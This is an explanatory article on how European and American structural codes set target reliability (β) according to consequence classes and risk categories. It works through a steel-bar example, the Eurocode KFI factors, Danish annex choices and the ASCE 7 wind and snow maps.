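# Consequence Classes and Target Reliability in Structural Codes

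## What is a target reliability, and why should it depend on the consequences of failure?

A structural code is a set of technical rules for designing buildings, bridges and other works that carry load. No design is perfectly safe, so the committees that write modern codes accept a small computed probability of failure and set the margins of safety so that ordinary designs come out near it. This accepted level is the target reliability, usually written as an index on which a higher number means a safer structure. The target also rises with the harm that a collapse would do, so it is higher for a grandstand than for a shed full of straw. European codes group structures by this harm into consequence classes, and American codes group them into risk categories.

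Engineers use probability because they cannot know the heaviest snow a roof will carry over the next fifty years, or the exact strength of the steel the mill will deliver. NIST, the United States standards institute, adds that methods of structural analysis are also uncertain, since even with computers they remain models of reality. Civil engineers depend on calculation more than other engineers do, because a bridge is too large and too specific to its purpose to build a test copy first. *Reliability Analysis Principles*, from the research body the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. One belongs to the thing itself and changes only if the engineer changes the thing, for instance by picking another grade of steel. The other shrinks with more data or a better method of calculation.

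### Limit states and the reliability index

Engineers must define failure before they can assign it a probability. They do so with limit states, conditions beyond which a structure no longer meets a requirement. Ultimate limit states concern collapse and the safety of people. Serviceability limit states concern problems in normal use, such as a floor that shakes underfoot. Codes treat the boundary as sharp, though JCSS concedes that the real one may be blurred.

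Let R stand for the strength of a structural member and S for the effect of the load on it. The member fails if R is less than S. Both are random variables, so the safety margin M = R − S is one too, and the probability of failure P is the probability that M falls below zero. If R and S are independent and each follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, M is normal as well. Its mean is the mean strength minus the mean load, and its standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter) is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations. The reliability index β is then

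β = (mean of M) / (standard deviation of M)

so that β counts how many standard deviations lie between the average margin and the point of failure. The probability follows from P = Φ(−β). Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a given value.

Real margins are seldom exactly normally distributed. When they aren't, engineers compute P by other means and convert it with β = −Φ⁻¹(P), so β is another way of writing P. ISO 2394, *General principles on reliability for structures* (2015), defines the index as a "substitute for the failure probability".

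| β | P = Φ(−β) | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.067 | 15 |
| 2.0 | 0.023 | 44 |
| 2.5 | 0.0062 | 160 |
| 3.0 | 0.0013 | 740 |
| 3.5 | 0.00023 | 4,300 |
| 3.8 | 0.000072 | 14,000 |
| 4.0 | 0.000032 | 32,000 |
| 4.5 | 0.0000034 | 290,000 |
| 5.0 | 0.00000029 | 3.5 million |

Raising β from 3 to 3.5 divides the probability of failure by about six, while raising β from 4.5 to 5 divides the probability by about twelve. A value of β also means little without its reference period, the time over which the engineer calculates the probability of failure, usually one year or 50 years.

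### A bar worked by hand

Köhler (2025), in *Structural Safety Criteria*, explains the method using a single bar under load. The material's strength and the load are both normally distributed. The strength has a mean of 1 kilonewton per square millimetre and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the load has a mean of 1 kilonewton and a standard deviation of 0.34. The designer chooses only the bar's cross-sectional area, a, in square millimetres.

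The strength of the whole bar is a times the strength of the material, so it has mean a and standard deviation 0.10a. The margin therefore has mean a − 1 and variance 0.01a² + 0.34², which gives

β = (a − 1) / √(0.01a² + 0.1156)

For a target, take 3.8, the value for ordinary structural members over 50 years in CEN's *Eurocode* (2002), the European standard EN 1990. Put 3.8 in place of β, square both sides and collect terms:

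(a − 1)² = 14.44 × (0.01a² + 0.1156)

0.8556a² − 2a − 0.6693 = 0

The positive root is a ≈ 2.63. (Köhler's slide has 2.615, which would make β 3.77.) The average bar is then 2.63 times as strong as the average load requires, and the chance of failure is about 7 in 100,000.

That answer holds only for the distributions assumed. Later in the same course, Köhler keeps the means and standard deviations but gives the load a Gumbel distribution, which engineers often use for extreme loads and which makes very high values more likely. He gives the strength a lognormal distribution, which cannot go below zero. The same bar of 2.63 square millimetres then has a β of only about 2.9, and its computed chance of failure is about 25 times higher. A target therefore makes sense only together with the kind of model that engineers will use to check against it, and ISO includes this warning in its definition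 of a reliability target.

### What designers do instead

Few designers ever run this calculation. Köhler calls it cumbersome, and a real building has a great many members. Everyday design uses partial factors. The designer takes one fixed value for strength and one for load, pushes each in the unfavourable direction, and checks that the strength still covers the load:

a · c / γ_C ≥ γ_S · s

Here c and s are characteristic values, which are cautious estimates of strength and load. CEN sets a material's characteristic strength at the value that only 5 percent of specimens would fall below. For snow and wind, it uses the load that has a 2 percent chance of being exceeded in any one year. The two γ terms are partial factors, one dividing the strength and the other multiplying the load. For buildings, EN 1990 recommends multiplying the structure's own weight by 1.35 and variable loads, such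 as crowds or snow, by 1.5.

The probability is still in there, but the code committee has dealt with it in advance. One recipe in EN 1990 starts from the target β. The committee picks a design load with a chance of exceedance of Φ(−0.7β), and a design strength such that the chance of falling short is Φ(−0.8β). For the bar, with β at 3.8:

- design load = 1 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 0.34 ≈ 1.90 kilonewtons
- design strength = 1 − 0.8 × 3.8 × 0.10 ≈ 0.70 kilonewtons per square millimetre

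Dividing the design load by the design strength gives an area of about 2.74, roughly 4 percent more than the exact answer. The partial factors are the ratios between these design values and the characteristic ones. The 5 percent point of the material's strength is 0.84, so γ_C is 1.20. If the committee takes the 2 percent point of the load, 1.70, as characteristic, γ_S is 1.12. With these two factors, a designer can size the bar by multiplication and division without knowing β.

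Köhler (2020) points out in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making* that one set of factors has to serve a whole range of design situations, so it matches the target only approximately in any one of them. For most of the factors now in use, CEN relied chiefly on calibration to long building experience and much less on procedures like the one above. EN 1990 also allows designers to work directly with probabilities, on conditions that the national authority may set.

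### The barn and the stadium

If more material always lowers the probability of failure, why does anyone stop adding it? Increasing the bar's area from 2.5 to 3 square millimetres lowers its chance of failure from about 1 in 5,300 to about 1 in 194,000, a reduction of roughly 18 in 100,000.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the bar holds up the roof of a barn, where a collapse would ruin 100,000 euros' worth of hay and machinery. The extra steel then avoids an average loss of 18 euros. In a stadium where the same collapse would cost 200 million euros, it avoids an average loss of about 37,000 euros, not counting deaths. The steel costs the same in both places, so it may well not be worth buying for the barn but plainly is for the stadium. The stadium's designer should therefore keep adding material long after the barn's designer has stopped. The target is, in essence, the probability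 of failure at which each designer should stop.

The target depends on both the harm that failure would do and the cost of preventing it. An old stadium holds the same crowd as a new one, yet JCSS's *Target Reliability* generally recommends a lower target for existing structures, because strengthening something already built usually costs much more than adding steel during design. The JCSS sets out its recommended values in a grid of harm against the relative cost of safety, and across that grid the target varies more with cost than with harm. For a reference period of one year and normal costs, β rises from 3.7 for minor consequences to 4.4 for large ones. For moderate consequences, it ranges from 3.3 where safety is expensive to 4.4 where it is cheap.

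CEN lists four considerations for choosing a reliability level, but they reduce to the same pair. One is the expense of reducing the risk. The other three concern harm: the consequences of failure, the public's aversion to it, and the way it happens. The way a structure fails affects harm because people have time to get away from a beam that sags but not from one that snaps.

The argument is easiest to accept when the loss is mostly money. JCSS admits that the best level becomes controversial once lives are at stake, and a farmhand who happens to be in the barn could reasonably object to the lower target. Part of the reply is that the lowest European class is meant for buildings that people do not normally enter. Köhler's 2020 note adds a second test, under which the cheapest design overall is acceptable only if it also includes enough spending for each life it could be expected to save.

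### Four documents and their standing

Most of the target reliability values that engineers debate come from four documents, which differ considerably in what they require.

EN 1990 is the lead standard of the Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design. It is published by CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, whose members, the national standards bodies, had to adopt the 2002 text as a national standard and withdraw conflicting standards by March 2010. Each country may still set certain values in a national annex, including the partial factors, because safety regulation remains a national responsibility. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) computed the reliability index β for typical structural members designed with different countries' values. The results ranged from 2.9 for a composite floor slab in Latvia to 6.8 for a masonry wall in the United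 Kingdom. The JRC still judged the general level good, since a whole structure is normally more reliable than any one of its members.

The target values of β in EN 1990 are in annexes that CEN labels informative, and each country can decide how to apply them, so they are closer to advice than to law. The foreword to the British edition, *BS EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* (2002), published by the British standards body BSI, warns that complying with the standard gives no immunity from legal obligations. A second generation of Eurocodes is now replacing the first. According to BSI, the two will coexist until 30 March 2028, when it withdraws the older set.

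The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote ISO 2394 mainly for the committees that draft structural codes. It contains principles and definitions but no detailed design values. The standard describes three levels for making decisions about a structure. An engineer can weigh all the risks and costs directly, design to a target reliability, or use partial factors. According to Köhler, the more demanding levels serve to check and calibrate the simpler ones. ISO issued the present edition in 2015 and confirmed it in May 2026.

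The JCSS Probabilistic Model Code is guidance from researchers, and builders have to follow it only if a contract or an authority requires it. A liaison committee of international engineering associations set up the JCSS in 1971 to improve general knowledge of structural safety, and its papers became background for several ISO documents and for the Eurocodes. The Model Code provides what a full probability calculation needs, including distributions for loads and strengths. The JCSS calls it a "first attempt" and treats its probabilities as degrees of belief, which are at best estimates of how often events occur.

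ASCE 7, from the American Society of Civil Engineers, is the American standard for loads, including the weight of the building and its contents, wind, snow, flood, earthquake and tsunami. It is not legally binding by itself, but ASCE explains that the International Building Code adopts it by reference, and states and cities across the country enact that model code as law. According to *Minimum Design Loads and Associated Criteria for Buildings and Other Structures*, a fact sheet from the federal emergency agency, FEMA, any building within the scope of the code must follow the wind provisions of ASCE 7.

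## How does Europe assign a consequence class, and what does the class change?

In Annex B of EN 1990:2002, CEN sorts structures into three consequence classes, CC1 to CC3, by the harm their failure would cause. Each has a matching reliability class, RC1 to RC3, which sets the target reliability. CEN also provides a load multiplier, KFI, that moves an ordinary partial-factor design from one target towards the next.

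| | CC1 / RC1 | CC2 / RC2 | CC3 / RC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence for human life | Low | Medium | High |
| Economic, social or environmental harm | Small or negligible | Considerable | Very great |
| Examples | Storage barns, greenhouses | Homes, offices | Grandstands, concert halls |
| β over 50 years | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Computed chance of failure over 50 years | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 117,000 |
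| KFI | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

A structure belongs in CC1 only if its failure would cause little loss of life and little economic, social or environmental damage. It belongs in CC3 if either kind of harm would be severe, so a remote, unstaffed tank whose rupture would poison a river could be a CC3 structure even though nobody is likely to die. CEN also gives β values for a single year, which are higher than the 50-year values because the structure has less time to fail.

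CEN calls these β values minimum values in Annex B and target values in Annex C. Köhler points out that the difference matters, because no design may fall below a minimum, but designs need only come out near a target on average, so some will be below it. According to a note in the 2002 text, ordinary Eurocode design generally gives a β above 3.8. Formichi (2025), who chairs the committee responsible for EN 1990, presents a looser reading in *The Second Generation Eurocodes*, quoting a background report according to which such designs meet 3.8 on average.

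### Who chooses the class

In the clause that defines the classes, CEN does not specify who chooses between them. Under a general rule in the 2023 edition, the relevant authority specifies matters that the code leaves open, and where it hasn't, parties such as the designer and the client agree on them for the project. The owner, who pays for the steel, may therefore help judge how severe the consequences of a collapse would be, unless the authority has already specified the class.

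Denmark has largely settled how to assign a class. Danish Standards' *National Annex to Eurocode 0* (2021) made Annex B binding there and replaced CEN's short list of examples with a longer one. Homes and offices go into CC3 if the floor of the top storey is more than 12 metres above the ground. With three-metre storeys, a five-storey block of flats stays in CC2 and a six-storey block moves up to CC3. CEN's examples put residential and office buildings in CC2 without mentioning height.

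The class also depends on a structure's surroundings. On the Danish list, a large silo near a town is in CC3 and one far from any town is in CC1. Even if the two silos are identical, the one near the town must be designed for loads 22 percent higher (1.1 divided by 0.9), because it could fall on people.

A single member can have a higher or lower class than the whole structure, because codes consider the consequences of each failure mode. According to Vrouwenvelder's *Target reliabilities in codes of practice*, a code committee usually makes a rough assessment of those consequences and uses it to derive a class, then a minimum reliability and finally a set of partial factors. Losing a column that carries six floors is far more serious than losing a roof beam that carries a few square metres of roof, even in the same building. Danish Standards allows a lower class for many members outside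 the main structure, such as roofs, stairways and balconies. Partitions, cladding and the lintels over doors and windows are in CC1.

CEN says its reliability requirements currently apply to structural members. The β of 4.3 for a concert hall in CC3 therefore applies to each beam or column, and CEN sets no β for the hall as a whole.

### How KFI works

KFI multiplies the partial factors on loads. With the factors that CEN recommends for buildings, a CC3 designer multiplies the structure's own weight by 1.1 × 1.35 = 1.485 and a variable load by 1.1 × 1.5 = 1.65. In CC1, these factors fall to 1.215 and 1.35.

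The multiplier, KFI, applies only to unfavourable loads, those that push the structure towards failure. Suppose a light canopy weighs 10 kilonewtons and wind pulls it upward with a force of 6 kilonewtons, so its weight helps to hold it down. For checks of this kind, Danish Standards multiplies helpful weight by 0.9 and the wind by 1.5. In CC2 both forces come to 9 kilonewtons and the canopy just passes. In CC3 the uplift becomes 1.1 × 9 = 9.9 kilonewtons while the weight stays at 9, so the designer has to add an anchor to resist the remaining 0.9. If KFI multiplied the weight as well, both forces would rise to 9.9 and the higher class would change nothing.

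CEN introduces KFI for conditions of normal use, and the Danish load combinations for fire, other accidents and earthquakes do not include it. The Eurocodes have a separate importance factor for earthquakes. Instead of applying KFI, designers could account for the class by raising the divisor on strength, but CEN notes that they do not normally do so except for fatigue, the slow cracking of metal under repeated load.

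For the highest class, CEN normally prefers other measures to the load factor KFI, such as having a separate organisation check the design. A lighting pole, by contrast, might be in RC1 to save material but still get the inspection that goes with a higher class. A class can therefore involve design checks and inspection as well as a load factor, though an engineer can calculate only the load factor's effect.

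### What a tenth more load buys

Köhler's bar, for which a β of 3.8 required an area of 2.63 square millimetres, makes that calculation short. The other two targets give

0.8911a² − 2a − 0.2589 = 0, so a ≈ 2.37 for β = 3.3

0.8151a² − 2a − 1.1374 = 0, so a ≈ 2.93 for β = 4.3

The three steel areas are 0.90, 1.00 and 1.11 times the middle one, almost exactly the three values of KFI. Each step up requires about 11 percent more steel. The first step reduces the computed probability of failure by a factor of 6.7, and the second reduces it by a further factor of 8.5.

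The match is expected, because CEN offers KFI as one way to produce the differences in β between the classes. In the partial-factor check, the required area is proportional to the design load, so multiplying the load by 1.1 also multiplies the area by 1.1. The KFI values should therefore be close to the ratios between the areas, at least for common types of load and strength.

A slightly different model makes it easier to see when the match holds. Suppose that strength and load are both lognormal, and let V be the standard deviation of the logarithm of their ratio, which is roughly their combined relative scatter. Then β is the logarithm of the ratio of the median strength to the median load, divided by V. Making the member K times stronger raises β by

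Δβ = ln K / V

Increasing strength by 10% (K = 1.1) raises β by ln(1.1)/V, or about 0.095/V. Consecutive classes differ by 0.5 in β, so this is enough to move up a class only if V is about 0.19 or less. If V is 0.4, β rises by only 0.24.

The choice of distribution matters as well. In the table below, the designer takes the middle area, 2.63, and simply multiplies it by KFI.

| KFI | Area (mm²) | β, normal load and strength | β, Gumbel load and lognormal strength |
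|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.37 | 3.31 | 2.61 |
| 1.0 | 2.63 | 3.80 | 2.90 |
| 1.1 | 2.90 | 4.25 | 3.17 |

In the last column, moving up one class raises the reliability index by less than 0.3 and makes failure only about 2.5 times less likely. The bar would need about 19 percent more area to raise the index the full 0.5 above the middle value.

Köhler found the same weakness in a fuller case study in 2020, which covered members of structural steel, reinforced concrete and glued laminated timber, each carrying its own weight and one variable load such as wind. The yearly maximum of the variable load followed a Gumbel distribution with a standard deviation of 40 percent of its mean. Köhler designed the members with the Eurocode factors, varied the share of the load that came from self-weight, and computed β for one year with KFI at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The β values of the classes were closer together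 than their targets. Within one class, β also varied with the mix of loads, by about as much as the RC1 and RC3 targets differ. A CC3 member can therefore have a lower computed β than a CC2 member with a more favorable mix of loads.

The computed values were also systematically below CEN's minimums. That result depends more on the assumed distributions, which Köhler calls indicative, and the note is a draft. The finding about the spacing is more robust, though Köhler acknowledges that it would also weaken if loads varied less.

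### Denmark's choices

Danish Standards kept the recommended KFI of 1.1 for CC3 and 1.0 for CC2. For CC1, it kept 0.9 for strength checks but set the factor at 1.0 for overturning and uplift checks, so the wind loads used to check whether a barn could blow away are not reduced.

CC1 does not lower KFI for foundations in Denmark either. Until 2021, Danish rules put every foundation in CC2, even under a CC1 building. The 2021 annex allows a CC1 foundation, under a barn for example, but sets KFI for CC1 geotechnical structures at 1.0, the same as for CC2. Any saving has to come from other requirements that depend on the class, such as the amount of checking. In the main checks for geotechnical structures, Danish Standards also applies KFI to strength, so a higher class reduces the design strength of the soil and the structure's materials.

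Danish Standards' *Nationalt anneks til Eurocode 0* (2024) replaced the 2021 annex but has the same KFI values and table of classes. The revision concerned robustness.

Denmark also set its own minimum β for a single year: 3.8, 4.3 and 4.7 for the three classes, where CEN recommends 4.2, 4.7 and 5.2. Taken at face value, these targets mean that Denmark accepts an annual probability of failure for an ordinary building about 6.6 times as high as CEN does. But for the middle class, the Danish annex also specifies the distributions used to calculate β, with Gumbel for variable loads, normal for permanent loads and lognormal for strength. As the bar shows, assuming a Gumbel load can lower the computed β of an unchanged member by 0.9, so Denmark's lower target does not necessarily mean a weaker building.

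KFI can be used to compare two classes within one country, but it is a poor guide to differences between countries. For example, a beam might carry 10 kilonewtons per metre of its own weight and 10 of imposed load. With CEN's recommended factors in their simplest form, a CC2 designer uses 13.5 + 15 = 28.5 kilonewtons per metre. A Danish designer in CC3 uses 1.1 × (10 + 15) = 27.5, which is lower despite the higher class, because Denmark multiplies self-weight by only 1.0 when a variable load is also acting. The Danish beam is not necessarily weaker, because countries also set their own factors on material strength.

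Outside Europe, Malaysia adopted the 2002 text as its own standard, with a Malaysian national annex to go with it.

### Vague words and few classes

CEN's class descriptions rate the consequence for loss of life as high, medium or low without giving any numbers, and some of the examples are circular. CC3 includes public buildings "where consequences of failure are high", and CC2 includes public buildings where they are medium. A designer who is unsure which applies has only the concert hall (CC3) and the office (CC2) to go by. A library or a school gymnasium could plausibly fall in either class.

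Denmark's 12-metre rule is one remedy because it replaces a judgement with a measurement, but it applies only to tall buildings. The same Danish list includes buildings with "large spans" that "many people" often use, and these phrases are as open to interpretation as CEN's wording.

The JCSS instead classes a structure by a ratio, ρ, which is the construction cost plus the direct cost of failure, divided by the construction cost. According to Köhler, the consequences are minor if ρ is below 2, moderate from 2 to 5 and large from 5 to 10. Although these boundaries are clear, engineers can disagree about what goes into the ratio. Köhler describes failure costs as highly uncertain and hard to estimate for any particular structure.

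The JCSS ratio ρ also ranks some structures differently from the Eurocode. If a stadium costs 60 million euros to build and its collapse would cost another 200 million, ρ is 260/60, or about 4.3, and the consequences count as moderate. CEN, however, gives a grandstand as an example of CC3. The rankings differ because the JCSS ratio measures harm relative to the price of the building, as an argument about cost requires, whereas CEN's wording concerns the size of the harm itself.

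Köhler also objects that the classes formally grade only one of CEN's four considerations for choosing a reliability level, the consequences of failure. The most serious omission is the cost of preventing failure, because it affects β more than the consequences do in the JCSS grid. Two CC2 members get the same KFI even if strengthening one costs ten times as much as strengthening the other.

The argument for a few broad classes is that a code has to serve many designers, though Köhler accepts that each requirement then suits individual structures less precisely. The case study of KFI gives a better reason. If β already varies within a class by as much as the difference between the RC1 and RC3 targets, the load factors cannot control computed reliability finely enough to justify splitting three classes into six. Clearer definitions seem more useful than more classes, because a building in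 the wrong class gets the wrong checking as well as the wrong load factor.

### Five classes in the second generation

CEN published the second edition of EN 1990 in March 2023 and moved the classes from the optional annex into the main text, in a clause on the consequences of failure. Countries can still make national choices in that clause. Formichi says the new definitions are general enough for all types of structure, while Annex A gives specific examples for each type. CEN has since renamed the standard EN 1990-1, because a second part will cover existing structures.

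The examples matter most for structures other than buildings, because uses such as "office" don't help classify them. In the 2023 edition, the headings for towers, silos, crane supports and coastal structures were on a single page. Amendment A1, which CEN issued in March 2026, supplied the application rules for all four.

The new edition also adds a class at each end of the scale. CC0 lies below CC1, and designers may use either the Eurocodes or other provisions for it. CC0 accompanies a new definition of "elements other than structural", which are finishing elements such as partitions, cladding, suspended ceilings and pipes. CEN defines these partly by their having the lowest consequence of failure, so this now helps determine whether an element counts as part of the structure. Denmark had been listing partitions and cladding under CC1.

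CC4 is the class above CC3, for the gravest cases. In 2002, CEN had no such class and noted only that any member above RC3 needs individual consideration. The ordinary Eurocode rules are still meant for CC1 to CC3. Neither addition divides CC2, the broad middle class.

KFI survives as the consequence factor. The target remains a national decision, and Formichi describes 3.8 as the central reference value in the Eurocodes.

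The old and new schemes overlap until March 2028, and countries have until September 2027 to adopt the amended standard. Under the UK foreword to CEN's new edition, the first generation remains the applicable standard during the overlap unless an authority or the project specification states otherwise. Designers may combine the two generations, but only with care and only if the result is no less reliable than the minimum in the older one. A concert hall being designed in Britain in late 2026 will therefore normally still take its class from the three-class scheme.

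## How do United States codes grade buildings by risk?

American codes sort buildings into four risk categories, I to IV, which determine how severe a storm or earthquake the designer has to allow for. The International Building Code (IBC) lists the kinds of building in each category, and ASCE 7 gives the loads. According to the International Code Council's *2024 IBC Significant Changes* (2024), a set of training slides from the code's publisher, Category I is for buildings that pose a low hazard to human life, Category II for ordinary buildings, Category III for buildings that pose a substantial hazard to human life, and Category IV for essential facilities.

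ASCE called risk categories "occupancy categories" until 2010. Ronald Hamburger, who chaired ASCE's task committee on general requirements, explains in *The Performance Basis for ASCE 7-10* (Modern Steel Construction, 2010) that risk depends on more than a building's occupancy. A water treatment plant that serves thousands of people and has no backup belongs in a higher category than one of many plants in a linked system, even if both have the same small staff. ASCE also dropped its detailed list of building types in ASCE 7-10 because, according to its commentary, acceptable risk is "an issue of public policy rather than purely a technical one" (quoted in Showalter and Hyde, *2024 IBC Significant Structural Changes Risk Categories (IBC Chapter 16)*, 2024). Communities may alter the IBC's list when they adopt it, and an owner may choose a higher category than the code requires.

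### Counting people

The Washington Administrative Code's *Section 1604—General design requirements* (2023) contains Washington State's version of the IBC list, which applied until March 2024.

| Category | Buildings |
|---|---|
| I | Farm buildings, minor storage, some temporary structures |
| II | Everything not listed in another category |
| III | Public assembly for more than 300 people; schools and day care for more than 250; colleges for more than 500; nursing homes with 50 or more residents; jails; any other building for more than 5,000; most power stations and water works; toxic or explosive stores that could threaten the public |
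| IV | Hospitals with surgery or emergency treatment; fire, police and ambulance stations; emergency shelters; air traffic control towers; critical defence buildings; highly toxic stores that could threaten the public |

According to a commentary posted on The Building Code Forum, Category III covers buildings with many occupants and buildings whose occupants, such as prisoners and nursing-home patients, cannot easily respond to an emergency. For this reason, 50 nursing-home residents are enough to reach Category III, but a theatre needs an audience of more than 300. American designers can classify the school gymnasium that was hard to classify in Europe, because any school for more than 250 people is in Category III. According to The NewsLink Group, a trade publisher, the ICC added a combined threshold of 2,500 people in 2021 for buildings with several assembly rooms.

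Occupant counts can also overstate a building's risk. The IBC assumes one occupant for every 200 square feet of parking garage, so a garage of more than a million square feet exceeded the 5,000-occupant threshold and could fall into Category III. Showalter and Hyde point out that 5,000 people are unlikely to be in a garage at once during a storm or earthquake. In 2024 the ICC put nearly all free-standing garages in Category II, whatever their size.

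Category IV is meant for buildings, such as fire stations, that should not be out of use for weeks or months after a disaster, as a Category II or III building may be. A fire station's collapse might kill fewer people than a theatre's, but the town will need its fire engines after an earthquake.

In 2024 the ICC extended Category IV to buildings whose loss of function would endanger people. It added most jails, public utilities that supply power or treat water, and every building that gives round-the-clock medical care to more than five people who cannot get themselves to safety. Nursing homes with fewer than 50 residents had previously been in Category II. According to Health Facilities Management's *ICC committee advances key code changes*, the ICC's healthcare committee argued in October 2025 for returning larger nursing homes, and hospitals without surgery or emergency treatment, to Category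 III, but the hearing committee rejected the proposal.

### Targets by category and by type of failure

Engineers had used target reliability values for each category for years before ASCE first published them, in its 2010 commentary. By 2016 they were in the standard itself. Hamburger explains that officials could already approve an unconventional design if it protected the public as well as the ordinary rules would, but no code defined equal protection. The table now gives engineers a number to meet. It covers ordinary loads, meaning everything except earthquakes and a few rare events. Each cell gives β and, in brackets, the annual probability of failure.

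| How the member fails | I | II | III | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually, and the damage does not spread widely | 2.5 (1.25 × 10⁻⁴) | 3.0 (3 × 10⁻⁵) | 3.25 (1.25 × 10⁻⁵) | 3.5 (5 × 10⁻⁶) |
| Suddenly, or the damage spreads widely | 3.0 (3 × 10⁻⁵) | 3.5 (5 × 10⁻⁶) | 3.75 (2 × 10⁻⁶) | 4.0 (7 × 10⁻⁷) |
| Suddenly, and the damage spreads widely | 3.5 (5 × 10⁻⁶) | 4.0 (7 × 10⁻⁷) | 4.25 (2.5 × 10⁻⁷) | 4.5 (1 × 10⁻⁷) |

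(Modern Steel Construction prints 5 × 10⁻⁵ in two of the cells where β is 3.5. This must be a misprint, because it would make a Category IV member likelier to fail than a Category II one.)

The β values cover 50 years and the failure probabilities cover one, so a β of 3.0 corresponds here to a probability of 3 in 100,000, not 1.3 in 1,000. *Ground Snow Loads for ASCE 7-22*, by Maguire, Bean and colleagues, converts the Category II probability to about 30,000 years between failures. The paper adds that among 10,000 American communities, no more than about one should see failures from too much snow in any three years.

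The American target reliability index for an ordinary member is 3.0, compared with CEN's 3.8, which makes the calculated probability of failure about 19 times higher. As with Denmark's lower targets, this does not necessarily mean a weaker beam.

Moving from the top of a column to the bottom raises β by 1.0, as much as moving along a row from a barn to a hospital. A member of an ordinary office building that would snap and bring down much of the building therefore has a higher target (4.0) than a hospital beam that would sag and hurt nobody beyond the room (3.5). Designers rarely look up the row themselves, because the committees that write the standards for steel, concrete and other materials use these β values to set resistance factors, the multipliers that reduce a member's calculated strength.

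This second scale is older than ASCE's table. *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder, 2023) reproduces a 1978 table by the NKB, the building regulations committee of the Nordic countries. The table's β values are for one year. A ductile member bends or stretches before it breaks, while a brittle one breaks without warning.

| Consequences | Ductile | Ductile, no extra capacity | Brittle |
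|---|---|---|---|
| Less serious | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Serious | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Very serious | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.2 |

Each step to the right or downward in the NKB table makes failure about ten times less likely, so the NKB gave a loss of warning the same weight as a step up in consequences. ASCE gives the type of failure more weight than the consequences. A step down its table makes failure four to eight times less likely, but a step from Category II to III, or from III to IV, reduces the likelihood by a factor of less than three. The NKB's scale for failure type graded only the member's own behaviour, whereas ASCE's also includes whether damage spreads, which depends on where the member sits in the frame. CEN has no such scale in its three classes, although it lists the way a structure fails among the considerations for choosing a reliability level.

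### From multipliers to maps

For many years American designers met the higher targets by multiplying loads by importance factors, much like KFI. Just before the 2022 edition, the snow factors were 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for Categories I to IV, and the ice thickness factors were 0.8, 1.0, 1.15 and 1.25. ASCE has now removed both sets.

Like KFI, a fixed multiplier raises β less where V, the combined scatter of load and strength, is larger. A factor of 1.2 raises β by 0.5, the difference between the targets for Risk Categories II and IV, only where V is about 0.36. Where snowfall is more erratic and V is 0.6, the same factor raises β by only 0.3.

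ASCE uses a separate load map for each category, an approach it introduced for wind in 2010. The wind maps show the wind speed for a given return period, the average time between winds at least that strong. A 700-year wind has a 1 in 700 chance of occurring in any year, or about 7 percent in 50 years. The 2010 maps used return periods of 300 years for Category I, 700 for Category II and 1,700 for Categories III and IV together.

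The increase in design wind pressure from one risk category to the next now varies by location. In Panama City Beach, Florida, the International Code Council lists design wind speeds of 141 miles an hour for Category II and 146 for Category III. Pressure rises with the square of the speed, so it is about 7 percent higher for Category III. In Key West the speeds are 176 and 200, and the pressure is 29 percent higher.

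Categories III and IV have different targets, so they should not have shared a map. In *Risk-Informed Mean Recurrence Intervals for Updated Wind Maps in ASCE 7-16*, McAllister, Wang and Ellingwood (2018) wanted to find a return period for Category IV and to check whether the 2010 periods met the targets. Using updated wind data, they computed the reliability of members under wind and compared it with ASCE's table and with the reliability of members that carry only gravity loads.

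*Determining Mean Recurrence Intervals for Updated Wind Maps in ASCE 7-16*, NIST's summary of the study, reports that in analyses from the early 1980s, members appeared less reliable under wind than under gravity loads. McAllister and colleagues traced much of the difference to wind direction. The strongest wind seldom comes from the direction that loads a building most, so designers reduce the calculated load by a directionality factor. With better data for that factor from recent wind-tunnel tests, the computed reliability under wind rose to about the level for gravity loads.

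The study confirmed return periods of 300, 700 and 1,700 years for the first three categories and recommended 3,000 years for Category IV, which ASCE adopted in 2016. The result applies only to non-hurricane winds, so it does not show whether these periods suit hurricane-prone places such as Key West. The maps also extrapolate far beyond the wind records. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Lost in Load Factors*, they draw on more than 500 weather stations, each with at least 15 years of records.

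### The 2022 snow maps

Before 2022, a designer took the 50-year snow load and multiplied it by 1.6. The researchers who derived this factor in 1980 had averaged the behaviour of snow at eight locations, so it was too high for some places and too low for others. For the new maps, Maguire and colleagues worked backwards from the target at each site:

1. They fitted a statistical distribution to the snow records from each measuring station.
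2. They took a simple test member, a steel beam in a flat roof that weighs 15 pounds per square foot.
3. They simulated the beam many times with random snow loads and random strengths.
4. They found the design snow load at which the beam just reached the target β, and repeated this for each risk category.

They did this for nearly 8,000 locations and used a mapping method to fill in the places between them. The designer now applies the mapped load without a further multiplier. The ratio between the loads for different categories varies with the local climate.

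Most roof loads came out between 0.95 and 1.15 times the old ones, with an average of 1.05. Baltimore's factored ground load rose much more, from 40 pounds per square foot (25 × 1.6) to 60. The largest snow loads on record in Baltimore and Minneapolis are similar, but Minneapolis has a heavy load nearly every winter, while Baltimore's snow usually melts between storms and only occasionally piles up fast. A rare extreme can therefore exceed a normal year by much more in Baltimore than in Minneapolis. For two metal buildings in Baltimore, the new load added 6.5 and 8.7 percent to the weight of the structure but less than 1 percent to the total cost.

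Those costs are small, but the load is uncertain. No station has 150 years of records and many have under 50, so a target of one failure in 30,000 years depends on extending the fitted curve far beyond any measured load.

### Rain, floods and tornadoes

Rain and flood requirements now also vary with risk category. Under the 2024 IBC, designers use a 100-year rainstorm for the roofs of Category I and II buildings, a 200-year storm for Category III and a 500-year storm for Category IV. ENR's *ASCE Adds 500-Year Flood Protection to 7-22 Design Standard* reports that ASCE now requires designers to use the 500-year floodplain for all but the lowest-hazard structures. The International Code Council's *2027 International Building Code* also ties flood elevations and loads to the risk category.

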